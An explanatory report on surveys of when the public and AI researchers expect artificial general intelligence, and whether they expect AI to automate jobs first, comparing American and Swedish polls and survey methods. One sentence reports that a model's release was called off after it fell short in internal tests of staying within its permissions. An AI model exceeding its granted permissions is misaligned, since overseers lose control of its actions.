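# When people expect artificial general intelligence, and whether today's AI will automate many jobs first

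## What AGI means and what the common view claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the full range of intellectual work people do, from keeping accounts to proving theorems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes it more loosely as "a system that can solve human-level problems" and calls building it safely its mission. AI researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive. When Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI exists and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

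A common view among people who don't work on AI falls somewhere between those two answers. It makes roughly these three claims: AGI is a long way off, it will require a big new idea or a new kind of computer, and the AI we already have will take over a lot of office jobs well before then.

1. AGI is far off.
2. AGI needs a breakthrough, meaning a new idea or a new kind of computing that more of the current methods would not supply.
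3. Current methods will automate many desk jobs first. (Desk work is work done mainly with information on a computer, not with the hands or body.)

The claims are separate, although the second seems to give the reason for the first. If AGI needs a breakthrough, and breakthroughs are rare, then it might seem that AGI must be far off. But a breakthrough could come next year. AGI could also be far off without needing a breakthrough, if current methods would eventually produce it but need far more computing power or data than anyone can supply soon. The third claim could be wrong because firms are slow to hand work to machines, or because AGI arrives too early for a long period of ordinary automation to come first.

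Some researchers hold one claim without the other. In the Cybernews poll, about 66% said that AGI exists or will exist within five years, while 52.4% said that reaching it takes a fundamental discovery. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 people gave both answers. They probably expect the discovery soon, though a few may have misread a question.

The first claim also doesn't give a number of years. In twenty years, someone now aged 60 will be past retirement, while an 18-year-old now choosing a trade will be in mid-career. One might call AGI "far off" and the other "soon", even if both expect it in twenty years.

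### Definitions of a general machine

There is no agreed test for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in use. (Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND Corporation report, and the researchers directed and checked it.) The definition in OpenAI's charter requires a system to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another compares the system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of thought, such as memory and reasoning. "Transformative AI" must change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could easily meet one of these definitions and miss another, so nobody can check a claim about AGI without first picking one. OpenAI made such a claim in September 2026, when it said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of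 the "AGI era", according to the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

People who run surveys have to choose a definition so that respondents know what event they are predicting. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and uses two definitions, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) prints in full. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines can do every task without human help, and do it both better and for less money than the people they would replace. *Full automation of labour* has arrived when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions leave out anything that depends on being human, such as sitting on a jury.

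Both definitions are demanding. Taken literally, "every task" includes wiring a house, which most people would not call intellectual work and which many definitions of AGI leave out. Cost also matters, so a machine that could do everything well but cost ten times a human's wage would not qualify. Researchers' forecasts for the two definitions are decades apart, even though both seem to describe almost the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

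HLMI also has an older, easier meaning, which causes some confusion. In an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom used the term for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The AI Impacts dates are for a much harder version, in which machines beat all human workers on quality and price in every kind of work.

### Current methods, and what they do in late 2026

"Current methods" here means large neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers first train a network on huge amounts of text and other material. They then improve it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes to better systems,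 which are more computing power for the first stage of training and, increasingly, techniques that developers apply afterwards. One of those techniques lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Whether that was a new idea or just good engineering is debatable, and the second claim is open to the same dispute because there is no sharp line between a breakthrough and an improvement.

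Narrow automation means that machines take over particular tasks or jobs without being able to do all the others. A system that accepts almost any request can still automate narrowly if it is good enough to replace people at only some things. Bengio and colleagues call this uneven performance "jagged". Early in 2026 they found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

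AI has changed since the chatbots of 2023 in ways that matter for judging all three claims. Those chatbots answered a typed question with text, and the user did the rest of the work. The leading systems of November 2026 take an assignment and a folder of files, work for a long time, and return a finished document or program. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026), it produces slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting, and it can match a company's slide template down to the font size. Basis, an accounting start-up that tested it early, said its average time for long accounting jobs fell by half. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes a typical test question, which is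 to work out from expenditure reports what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and helped engineers move software between systems where this had been infeasible. Anthropic also had Fable coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) for eight days. They built a working prototype of an operating system with windows, a login screen and an installer, as Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports. In another demonstration, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. AI has also advanced in physical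 work. Robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Most of this comes from companies describing their own products, and they choose which demonstrations to show, but some of the results they publish are unflattering. OpenAI reports that on the test with the Medicaid question, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It therefore got more than a third of them wrong at least once, which would be a concern in a job such as bookkeeping. OpenAI had also called off the October release of an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its permissions.

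Evidence from outside the big AI companies tends to cover older models. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of how well AI had done tasks from their own kind of job. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so these are not success rates for whole jobs.

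### What a machine can do and what a firm uses it for

Both AI Impacts definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Feasibility is whether a machine could do the work, and adoption is whether employers use it.

Suppose a firm has forty employees, and software can calculate their wages, deduct the tax and issue the payslips for less than a person would cost. The owner still gives the payroll to a clerk, who knows which people swapped shifts last week and makes a call when somebody's pay looks wrong. Automating the payroll is feasible, but the firm has not done it. A researcher who says that AI can do payroll and a clerk who says that her job is safe may therefore both be right.

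For a list of 39 specific tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded AI laboratories could, if it chose, get a machine to do it within a year. By that definition, a task can be feasible even when nobody sells a product that does it. A related term is *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure measures feasibility and does not forecast job losses, since a clerk whose tasks are mostly exposed might lose her job or might just finish earlier.

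Headlines often confuse the two. One of the best-known figures in this debate is Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs were at near-term risk of automation, which began with a small panel of machine-learning experts judging which of 70 jobs were "completely automatable" in 2013. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) objects that such forecasts take it for granted that firms will adopt the technology quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. They warn against expecting the same delay again, because software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

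The first two claims of the common view are about feasibility, while the third, that AI will take office jobs, is about adoption. People who make the third claim mean that someone will stop being paid. Evidence that a model can do some piece of desk work therefore supports only part of that claim, and the rest depends on what employers do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on an American poll from September 2026, reports that people are concerned AI may take jobs.

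### How to read a forecast

Most forecasts of AGI are given as a *50% year*, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AGI will have arrived. Someone whose 50% year is 2047 thinks it equally likely that AGI will still not exist at the end of 2047, and may see a real chance of it arriving much earlier. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

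A combined forecast takes some arithmetic. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, for instance 10% within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within sixty. They fitted a smooth curve to the three points (a gamma distribution), which gives that person's probability $F_i(t)$ that the event has happened by year $t$. Then they averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

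$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The group's 50% year is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches one half. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 80%, 60% and 10%. The average is 50%, so 2040 is the group's 50% year, even though nobody said 50% and one person thinks HLMI by then is very unlikely.

Other surveys report a median instead, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If three people give 50% years of 2030, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2040, and it would still be 2040 if the last person had said 2500. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians from a spring 2026 survey on when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate is its *time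 horizon*. The median 50% year was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. A median of 2030 means that about half the experts named 2030 or earlier, but it doesn't show how far apart their answers were.

Survey results also depend on who answered. In a representative sample, the pollster chooses or weights people so that the group resembles the whole population in traits such as age and region. The result then applies to that population, within a margin of error. Surveys of AI researchers mostly rely on volunteers from a list. For the latest AI Impacts round, in December 2024, the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. They got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek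 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The organisers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

An unrepresentative sample can distort a survey more than a small one. Müller and Bostrom's survey had 170 respondents, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of them came from a conference on AGI, a specialised field whose members had chosen to work on general intelligence, while only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Surveying another thousand people from similar conferences would have made the result look more precise but no more representative of AI researchers. Even in a random sample of 103 people, the size of the Cybernews poll, chance alone could shift a result by up to about ten percentage points. Pollsters can compare a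 sample of the general public with a census, but there is no census of AI researchers.

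## When the public expects AGI

In two national surveys of Americans about when AGI will arrive, the typical answer was ten years or less. In a Swedish survey, by contrast, about 72% of respondents said that machines will never do every type of job as well as people can. But the researchers asked about different events and offered different kinds of answers, so Americans and Swedes may disagree less than these figures suggest.

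### American forecasts before ChatGPT

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the results in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a longer report. Zhang and Dafoe's definition was easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition of the same term. Machines had to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human, whereas AI Impacts requires them to beat human workers at every task and to cost less. Their example of a task that counts was asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent asks. They told respondents to ignore anything that law or culture reserves for humans.

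| HLMI exists by | A quarter of respondents gave this chance or less | Median | A quarter gave this chance or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% |

The median respondent therefore thought HLMI slightly more likely than not within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using AI Impacts' method and found that the public gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. For the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016, that year was 2061.

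2026 is almost over, and no machine can do almost all economically relevant tasks, such as fitting a boiler or nursing a ward of patients, better than the median person. The forecast also gave a 50% chance that HLMI would come later, so one miss doesn't refute it. But forecasts that allowed more time now look better.

Some respondents agreed with the first claim of the common view. A quarter gave HLMI a 50% chance or less by 2038, which put even odds at least twenty years away. This group was probably well short of half, because the median for 2038 was 70%. If "far off" means twenty years or more, that was a minority opinion among Americans in 2018, at least under this definition of HLMI, which is fairly easy to meet.

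People with technical training were a little more cautious. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median probability of 73% for HLMI by 2068, compared with 88% for everyone else. The two groups' medians for 2028 were only four points apart. Even the technical group expected HLMI decades before the AI researchers did.

Zhang and Dafoe doubted that different definitions explained the gap between the public and the researchers, even though the researchers were forecasting a harder event. They thought the gap was too large, and they had seen similar answers in a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The median respondent in the pilot gave a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

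GovAI describes the pilot as using the AI Impacts definition, but the wording it prints is quite different. The printed version defines human-level AI as computer systems that "can operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much easier standard to meet than beating every worker at every task on both quality and price. The pilot shows that Americans gave early dates under two fairly easy definitions, but it doesn't show what dates they would have given under the hard one.

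In 2017, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, made a more direct comparison by surveying experts and non-experts on the same subject for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The median AI expert gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, while the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. Walsh also surveyed robotics experts, whose median was 2065 according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Different definitions can't easily explain the 22-year gap between AI experts and non-experts in the same survey, so this is better evidence that non-experts expected HLMI sooner.

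However, Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, who are probably more interested in AI than the average person. Their typical date was also 22 years away, which many people would call far off. Walsh concluded that technical barriers might give society more time to prepare than the public feared, and that public expectations might need "to be dampened". His conclusion assumes the experts were right, and AI researchers have since brought their own dates forward. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

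### American forecasts after ChatGPT

The earliest dates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, has run since 2021. For a 2023 supplement to it, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. They weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

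The AIMS survey asked people to guess "how many years from now" the "first artificial general intelligence will be created", and asked the same about human-level AI and artificial superintelligence. Respondents could enter a number, say that it already existed, or say that it would never exist. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the shares who chose the last two answers.

| | Median, in years from 2023 | "Already exists" | "Never" |
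|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2 | 34% | 2% |
| Human-level AI | 5 | 23% | 4% |
| Superintelligence | 5 | 24% | 3% |

In 2023, the typical American said AGI would arrive by 2025, but many respondents seem to have had something much weaker than AGI in mind. Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left all three terms undefined to see how people responded to the words themselves. The median date for AGI was three years before the median date for human-level AI, which makes little sense if AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Perhaps people heard "general" as "general-purpose" and thought of ChatGPT, which will discuss almost anything. That would also explain why a third of them said AGI already existed.

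"Human-level AI" is easier to understand without a definition, so the five-year answer is probably more informative than the two-year one. Five years is still a very short time. But slightly more people said that superintelligence existed than said that human-level AI did, so some of them can't have thought hard about either.

The medians leave out people who answered "never", but so few did that this hardly matters. The "already exists" answers matter more. For sentient AI (AI that can have good and bad experiences), *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) gives a median of ten years among people who expect it in the future, but five years when "already" is counted as zero. The AGI medians probably also count "already" as zero years. If so, Americans who thought AGI was still to come typically expected it later than 2025.

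There is less evidence on Americans' views since 2023 because the AGI question was part of a one-time supplement. The institute ran its main survey again in November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that 17% of a nationally representative sample believed sentient AI existed. The figure was 18.8% on a similar question in 2023, so belief in sentient AI hadn't grown as chatbots improved. Beliefs about AGI could have moved differently, since a person can think a machine is capable without thinking it feels anything.

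Two other American results concern whether AGI will come, but reveal little about when. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compared short surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023. Respondents in 2023 agreed more strongly that AGI was possible to build, but less strongly that anyone should build it. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 64% of Americans thought it likely that AI will do any intellectual task a human can. That wording is close to the usual meaning of AGI and names no jobs, but someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away could still agree with it.

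The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey asked the public when AI will reliably do day-long software tasks, a narrower event than AGI. The public's median answer was seven years later than the experts', the reverse of what Walsh found. People may give later dates when a question describes a concrete task instead of using a word such as "intelligence".

### The Swedish survey

The most detailed survey from outside the United States is Swedish. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 people aged 18 and over to take part between June and October 2024. People could answer online, and those who hadn't replied after several reminders got a paper questionnaire in the post. About 25% (1,026 people) completed the survey.

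Without using the term AGI, the researchers asked whether AI development would one day produce machines able to do every type of job as well as people. Respondents could answer that it will or that it will not, and those who said it will then picked one of six periods. Of the 938 people who gave usable answers, 28.4% expected such machines.

| When machines will do all types of jobs as well as humans | Share of respondents |
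|---|---|
| In less than 1 year | 0.7% |
| In 1–5 years | 4.1% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% |
| In 11–15 years | 6.7% |
| In 16–20 years | 3.1% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% |
| Never | 71.6% |

In the survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, about 70% of the respondents who expected AGI at all expected it within 15 years. The median answer in this group was 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their abstract that the public projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but their figures don't support this, since only 5.4% of respondents gave that answer.

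Few Swedes therefore hold the common view's first claim in its usual form, that AGI will come but not for a long time. Only 8.5% of respondents expected such machines to take more than 15 years to arrive. Most people who doubted that machines would soon do every job also doubted that they ever would.

Fors Connolly and colleagues expected people who know more about AI to give different dates, but found no clear evidence that they do. For machines that do all jobs, the correlation with the period people chose was 0.02 for self-rated knowledge of AI, 0.08 for education and 0.06 for gender, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For age it was −0.12, with older people giving slightly earlier dates. None of these correlations was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

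These figures cover only the roughly 270 people who chose a period, so they don't show who was more likely to say "never", and the paper doesn't give that breakdown. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents into optimists, ambivalents and sceptics by their answers on unemployment, democracy, living standards, medicine and superintelligence. People with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and people who rated their knowledge of AI as good had 2.78 times the odds. But the researchers left the AGI question out of the sorting because they considered such machines neither good nor bad in themselves, so an "optimist" could have given either answer to it.

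### Why Americans and Swedes may have answered differently

The wording of the Swedish question probably explains a large part of the difference. A respondent who can think of one job that a machine will never do as well as a person, such as a priest's or a nursery teacher's, has to answer "will not". Unlike the Swedish question, Zhang and Dafoe's asked only about "almost all" tasks and excluded those that law or culture reserves for people. AIMS respondents could interpret AGI however they liked.

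Fors Connolly and colleagues also suspect that their wording may have made respondents more sceptical, because AI researchers give far later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. More Swedes in their survey expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that can do all types of jobs (28.4%), yet a machine that escapes human control by being cleverer than everyone could presumably do most jobs. Many respondents therefore seem to have doubted that machines would do "all types of jobs", rather than that machines would become very intelligent.

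The answer options also differed. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities, so a person who thought HLMI had a 40% chance could say so. A Swede with the same opinion had to pick "will" or "will not", would probably have picked "will not", and would then have been counted under "never" in the table. This must have made the Swedish public look more certain than it was.

But it can't explain the whole gap. Three-quarters of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave HLMI at least a 70% chance by 2068, and nearly all of them would presumably have answered "will" if given the Swedish choice about the same event. That leaves about a quarter who might have said "will not", compared with 72% in Sweden.

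The AIMS surveys offer a rough test of how much a question's form affects the answers. When the researchers asked in 2023 how many years away sentient AI was, 10.0% of respondents chose "never". When they asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8% said no. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* warns against a direct comparison, because only the second question let people say that they weren't sure. But that option should have reduced the share who said no, and the share still more than doubled. Asking "how many years" implies that sentient AI is coming, and some doubters apparently accept that premise. The Swedish survey first asked people whether such machines would come, and only then asked for a date. Still, doubling the American "never" share for AGI would only raise it from 2% to 4%.

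The earlier questions in each survey may also have affected the answers. Pauketat and colleagues asked about the dangers of AI, including whether it was likely to cause human extinction, before they asked when AGI would arrive. People who have just thought about those dangers may find powerful AI easier to imagine. The Swedes had already answered questions about unemployment, democracy, living standards and medicine. Nobody has tested whether the order changed the answers in either survey.

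The survey dates don't help explain the gap. In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Americans gave HLMI better than even odds of arriving within ten years. The Swedes answered in 2024, when far more capable systems were in wide use, and most said "never". If seeing better AI leads people to expect AGI sooner, the Swedes should have given the earlier dates.

Sampling could explain a little of the difference. The AIMS researchers recruited from commercial panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, while the Swedish researchers drew people at random and sent paper forms to those who didn't go online. How researchers find respondents can affect the results even within one country. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute put the same questions to its usual American sample and to a "representative" sample from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Pauketat and colleagues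 found significant differences on 82% of the questions. In the Prolific sample, 64% of people had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the usual sample, and 11% believed that sentient AI existed, compared with 17%.

Those two samples were fairly close on most attitudes. For example, 66% of the usual sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Differences of that size are much too small to change whether most of the public expects AGI. The Swedish survey has its own sampling problem, because three-quarters of the people invited didn't complete it. Those with little interest in AI were probably more likely to ignore the invitation, but it's hard to say whether they would have answered "never" more often than the others.

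Swedes may also actually be more sceptical than Americans. If so, unfamiliarity with technology is probably not the reason, because Sweden is among the earliest countries in Europe to adopt new technology, which is partly why Fors Connolly and colleagues chose it. A survey that asked people in both countries the same question, with the same definition and answer options, could show how large the national difference is, but none of these surveys did that.

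## Whether the public expects jobs to go before AGI arrives

In a survey of Swedes by Fors Connolly and colleagues, 40.9% of respondents said that AI will lead to "a very large increase in unemployment", and 28.4% expected machines that can do every type of job. So at least some Swedes think AI could put a lot of people out of work without being able to do every job.

They also expect the unemployment sooner. Adding up the periods that people chose gives the share who expected each event by a certain point.

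| Expected within | Very large increase in unemployment | Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 years | 27.8% | 13.1% |
| 15 years | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| 20 years | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| Ever | 40.9% | 28.4% |

About twice as many people expected the unemployment within ten years as expected the machines in that time. Of those who expected the unemployment at all, 68% expected it within ten years, compared with 46% of those who expected the machines at all.

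These figures fit the order of events in the common view, but they are separate totals for two questions, so they don't show how any one person answered both. The paper doesn't include a cross-tabulation, which would count how many people gave each pair of answers.

The totals do put limits on the answer. Suppose that everyone who expected the machines within 15 years also expected the unemployment by then. That accounts for 19.8% of respondents, and leaves 15.9% who expected the unemployment within 15 years but the machines later or never. If the two groups overlapped less, the remainder would be larger. At least 16% or so of Swedes therefore expected very high unemployment to come first, and no more than 40.9% can have, because everyone else said it would never come. (These limits are approximate, since a few people answered only one of the questions.)

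So most Swedes don't expect AI to cause very high unemployment before AGI. But predicting very high unemployment is a stronger claim than the third claim of the common view, that current methods will automate many desk jobs. If an insurer replaced half its claims staff with software and they all found other work, unemployment wouldn't rise. Someone who expects this could hold the common view and still answer "will not".

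Among people who gave a date for both events, the dates had a correlation of 0.41, so those who expected the unemployment early also tended to expect the machines early. This doesn't show which they expected first, because the correlation would have been perfect even if everyone had put the unemployment ten years after the machines.

The other hint comes from how the researchers sorted respondents into three groups. In the "ambivalent" group, 70% expected a very large rise in unemployment and 65% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, compared with 21% and 11% of the "optimists". Swedes who expect AI to destroy jobs therefore seem more likely than others to expect extremely powerful AI, whereas the common view combines an expectation of job losses with doubts about AGI. This evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers did not use the all-jobs question to sort respondents.

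### What Americans expect for jobs in general

The closest American parallel is a pair of questions about the next 20 years that Pew Research Center asked in August 2024. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States, 5% thought it would lead to more, 14% expected no difference and 16% weren't sure. On the other question, 40% thought AI would become able to think on its own within those 20 years.

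By the same subtraction as before, at least 24% of Americans expected fewer jobs without saying that they expected AI to think for itself. Some of them may have been unsure about the second question. "Think on its own" is also vague, and it is not the same as doing all the intellectual work people do.

A bigger problem is that most of the AGI dates Americans have given in surveys fall within Pew's 20-year period. In the 2023 AIMS survey, for example, the typical answer was two years. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and job losses in 2035 would have told Pew that there will be fewer jobs, and so would someone who expects the job losses first. The 64% figure therefore shows that most Americans expect AI to reduce employment, but not that they expect this before AGI.

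Pew put the same question about jobs to 1,013 AI experts, drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Only 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs, 19% expected more, and a third thought AI would make little difference. The experts were also less concerned about job losses than the public, with 25% extremely or very concerned, compared with 56% of the public.

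It's not obvious which group is more likely to be right. The experts know more about the technology, but the number of jobs also depends on what employers do and what new work appears, and most AI researchers have no special knowledge of either. Pew also warns that the expert results represent only the experts who replied. Both surveys took place in 2024, before AI systems could take on long assignments and return finished work.

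Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs since then. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether advances in AI were likely to decrease "the number of job opportunities for people", increase it, or not make much of a difference.

| | Decrease | Increase | Not much difference | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 56% | 13% | 24% | 7% |
| March 2026 | 70% | 7% | 18% | 5% |

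Quinnipiac's 14-point rise in less than a year is too large to attribute to chance in a poll of this size (1,397 adults in 2026). Pew's earlier 64% is not part of the same trend, because Pew asked about "fewer jobs" over 20 years, while Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities" and gave no period. Someone looking for a first job could think that opportunities are shrinking even if the total number of jobs is stable.

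This difference in wording may explain why two polls found different age patterns. In Quinnipiac's poll, the youngest generation was the most pessimistic, with 81% of adults born from 1997 onwards expecting fewer opportunities. But in a May 2026 YouGov poll of 2,064 adults for CBS, younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, though most people in both age groups expected a reduction, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

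Other polls from 2026 had similar results. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that most Americans feared job losses from AI (The American Bazaar, *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, 2026). CBS's September poll of 2,051 adults found the same concern, and people who thought AI was poised to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects (CBS News).

In the autumn, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked adults what the government should do about AI, and about eight in ten said protecting the country's workforce was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Wanting protection is slightly different from expecting job losses, since people can want protection against something they think is unlikely. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast.

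People who expect job losses don't necessarily expect the economy to suffer. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that more than 7,300 American adults surveyed by the polling company CivicScience in October 2026 expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. In Pew's 2024 survey, only 21% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the economy. Opinion may have changed since, but the questions also differ. Someone who expects a few companies to get the profits could predict faster growth without calling the effect positive.

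### What people expect for their own jobs

People are much less worried about their own work. Thubron's *Americans are using AI more, but fear of job losses is growing* reports that 30% of employed people in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. That is less than half the share of adults who expected fewer opportunities for people in general. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves.

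The same gap existed before ChatGPT. Southeast Missourian's *Poll* describes an older AP-NORC survey in which 57% of Americans thought automation was unlikely to replace them or anyone in their household at work within ten years, even though most thought robots had already eliminated factory jobs. In the September 2026 CBS poll, more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, although they tended to think there would be fewer jobs overall.

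People can expect heavy job losses across the economy and also expect to keep their own jobs, and both beliefs can be correct. If AI eliminated one job in five, four workers in five would still keep theirs, so each worker could reasonably hold both beliefs. The beliefs would contradict each other only if people's average estimate of their own risk were lower than the share of jobs they expect to be lost.

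A survey that asked for probabilities suggests that workers don't think their own risk is low. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job within two years to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or programs. Workers who used the technology gave about the same answer as those who didn't.

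If that estimate were accurate, a fifth of workers would lose their jobs to AI in two years, and unemployment would rise very sharply unless most of them quickly found other work. Jobs would also disappear much faster than most Swedes expected. But workers probably don't really expect this. People who aren't used to giving probabilities may say "20%" when they mean that something is possible but unlikely. An average can also hide very different answers. It would be the same if one worker in five were certain of losing their job and the rest saw no risk.

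In May 2026, over half of workers said in CNBC and SurveyMonkey's *Quarterly AI & Jobs Survey* (2026) that AI would eventually be able to do at least some parts of their job as well as they could. This is a belief about what AI will be able to do, and workers who hold it may still expect to keep their jobs.

### Which jobs people think are at risk

The common view is specifically about desk jobs. The best evidence on whether the public shares that part of it is Pew's survey, which asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in particular occupations over 20 years. The table combines Pew's own figures with some of the expert results from NBC Miami.

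| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | AI experts expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 60% or more | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | About half or more | 50% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

The public expected the most job losses among cashiers, and similar losses among factory workers and journalists. People expected fewer losses among lawyers, who work mostly with documents, than among truck drivers, so they weren't dividing these occupations into desk work and manual work. They weren't dividing them by education either, since they expected more losses among teachers than among truck drivers.

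They may have been thinking of machines they had already seen. Most Americans have used a self-service checkout, and by 2024 many had watched a chatbot write an article or explain a maths problem, but few had shared a motorway with a driverless truck. That would explain the largest disagreement in the table, because the experts would have known more about progress in driverless vehicles. Some members of the public do worry about driverless trucks. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press in 2026 that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

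Pew's results don't include office clerks, bookkeepers or customer-service agents, whose work is closer to the usual idea of a desk job that a computer could take over. Many Americans might have put them among the jobs most at risk. Without them, the survey shows that the public thinks some desk jobs are at risk, but not whether people expect desk work to be automated before manual work.
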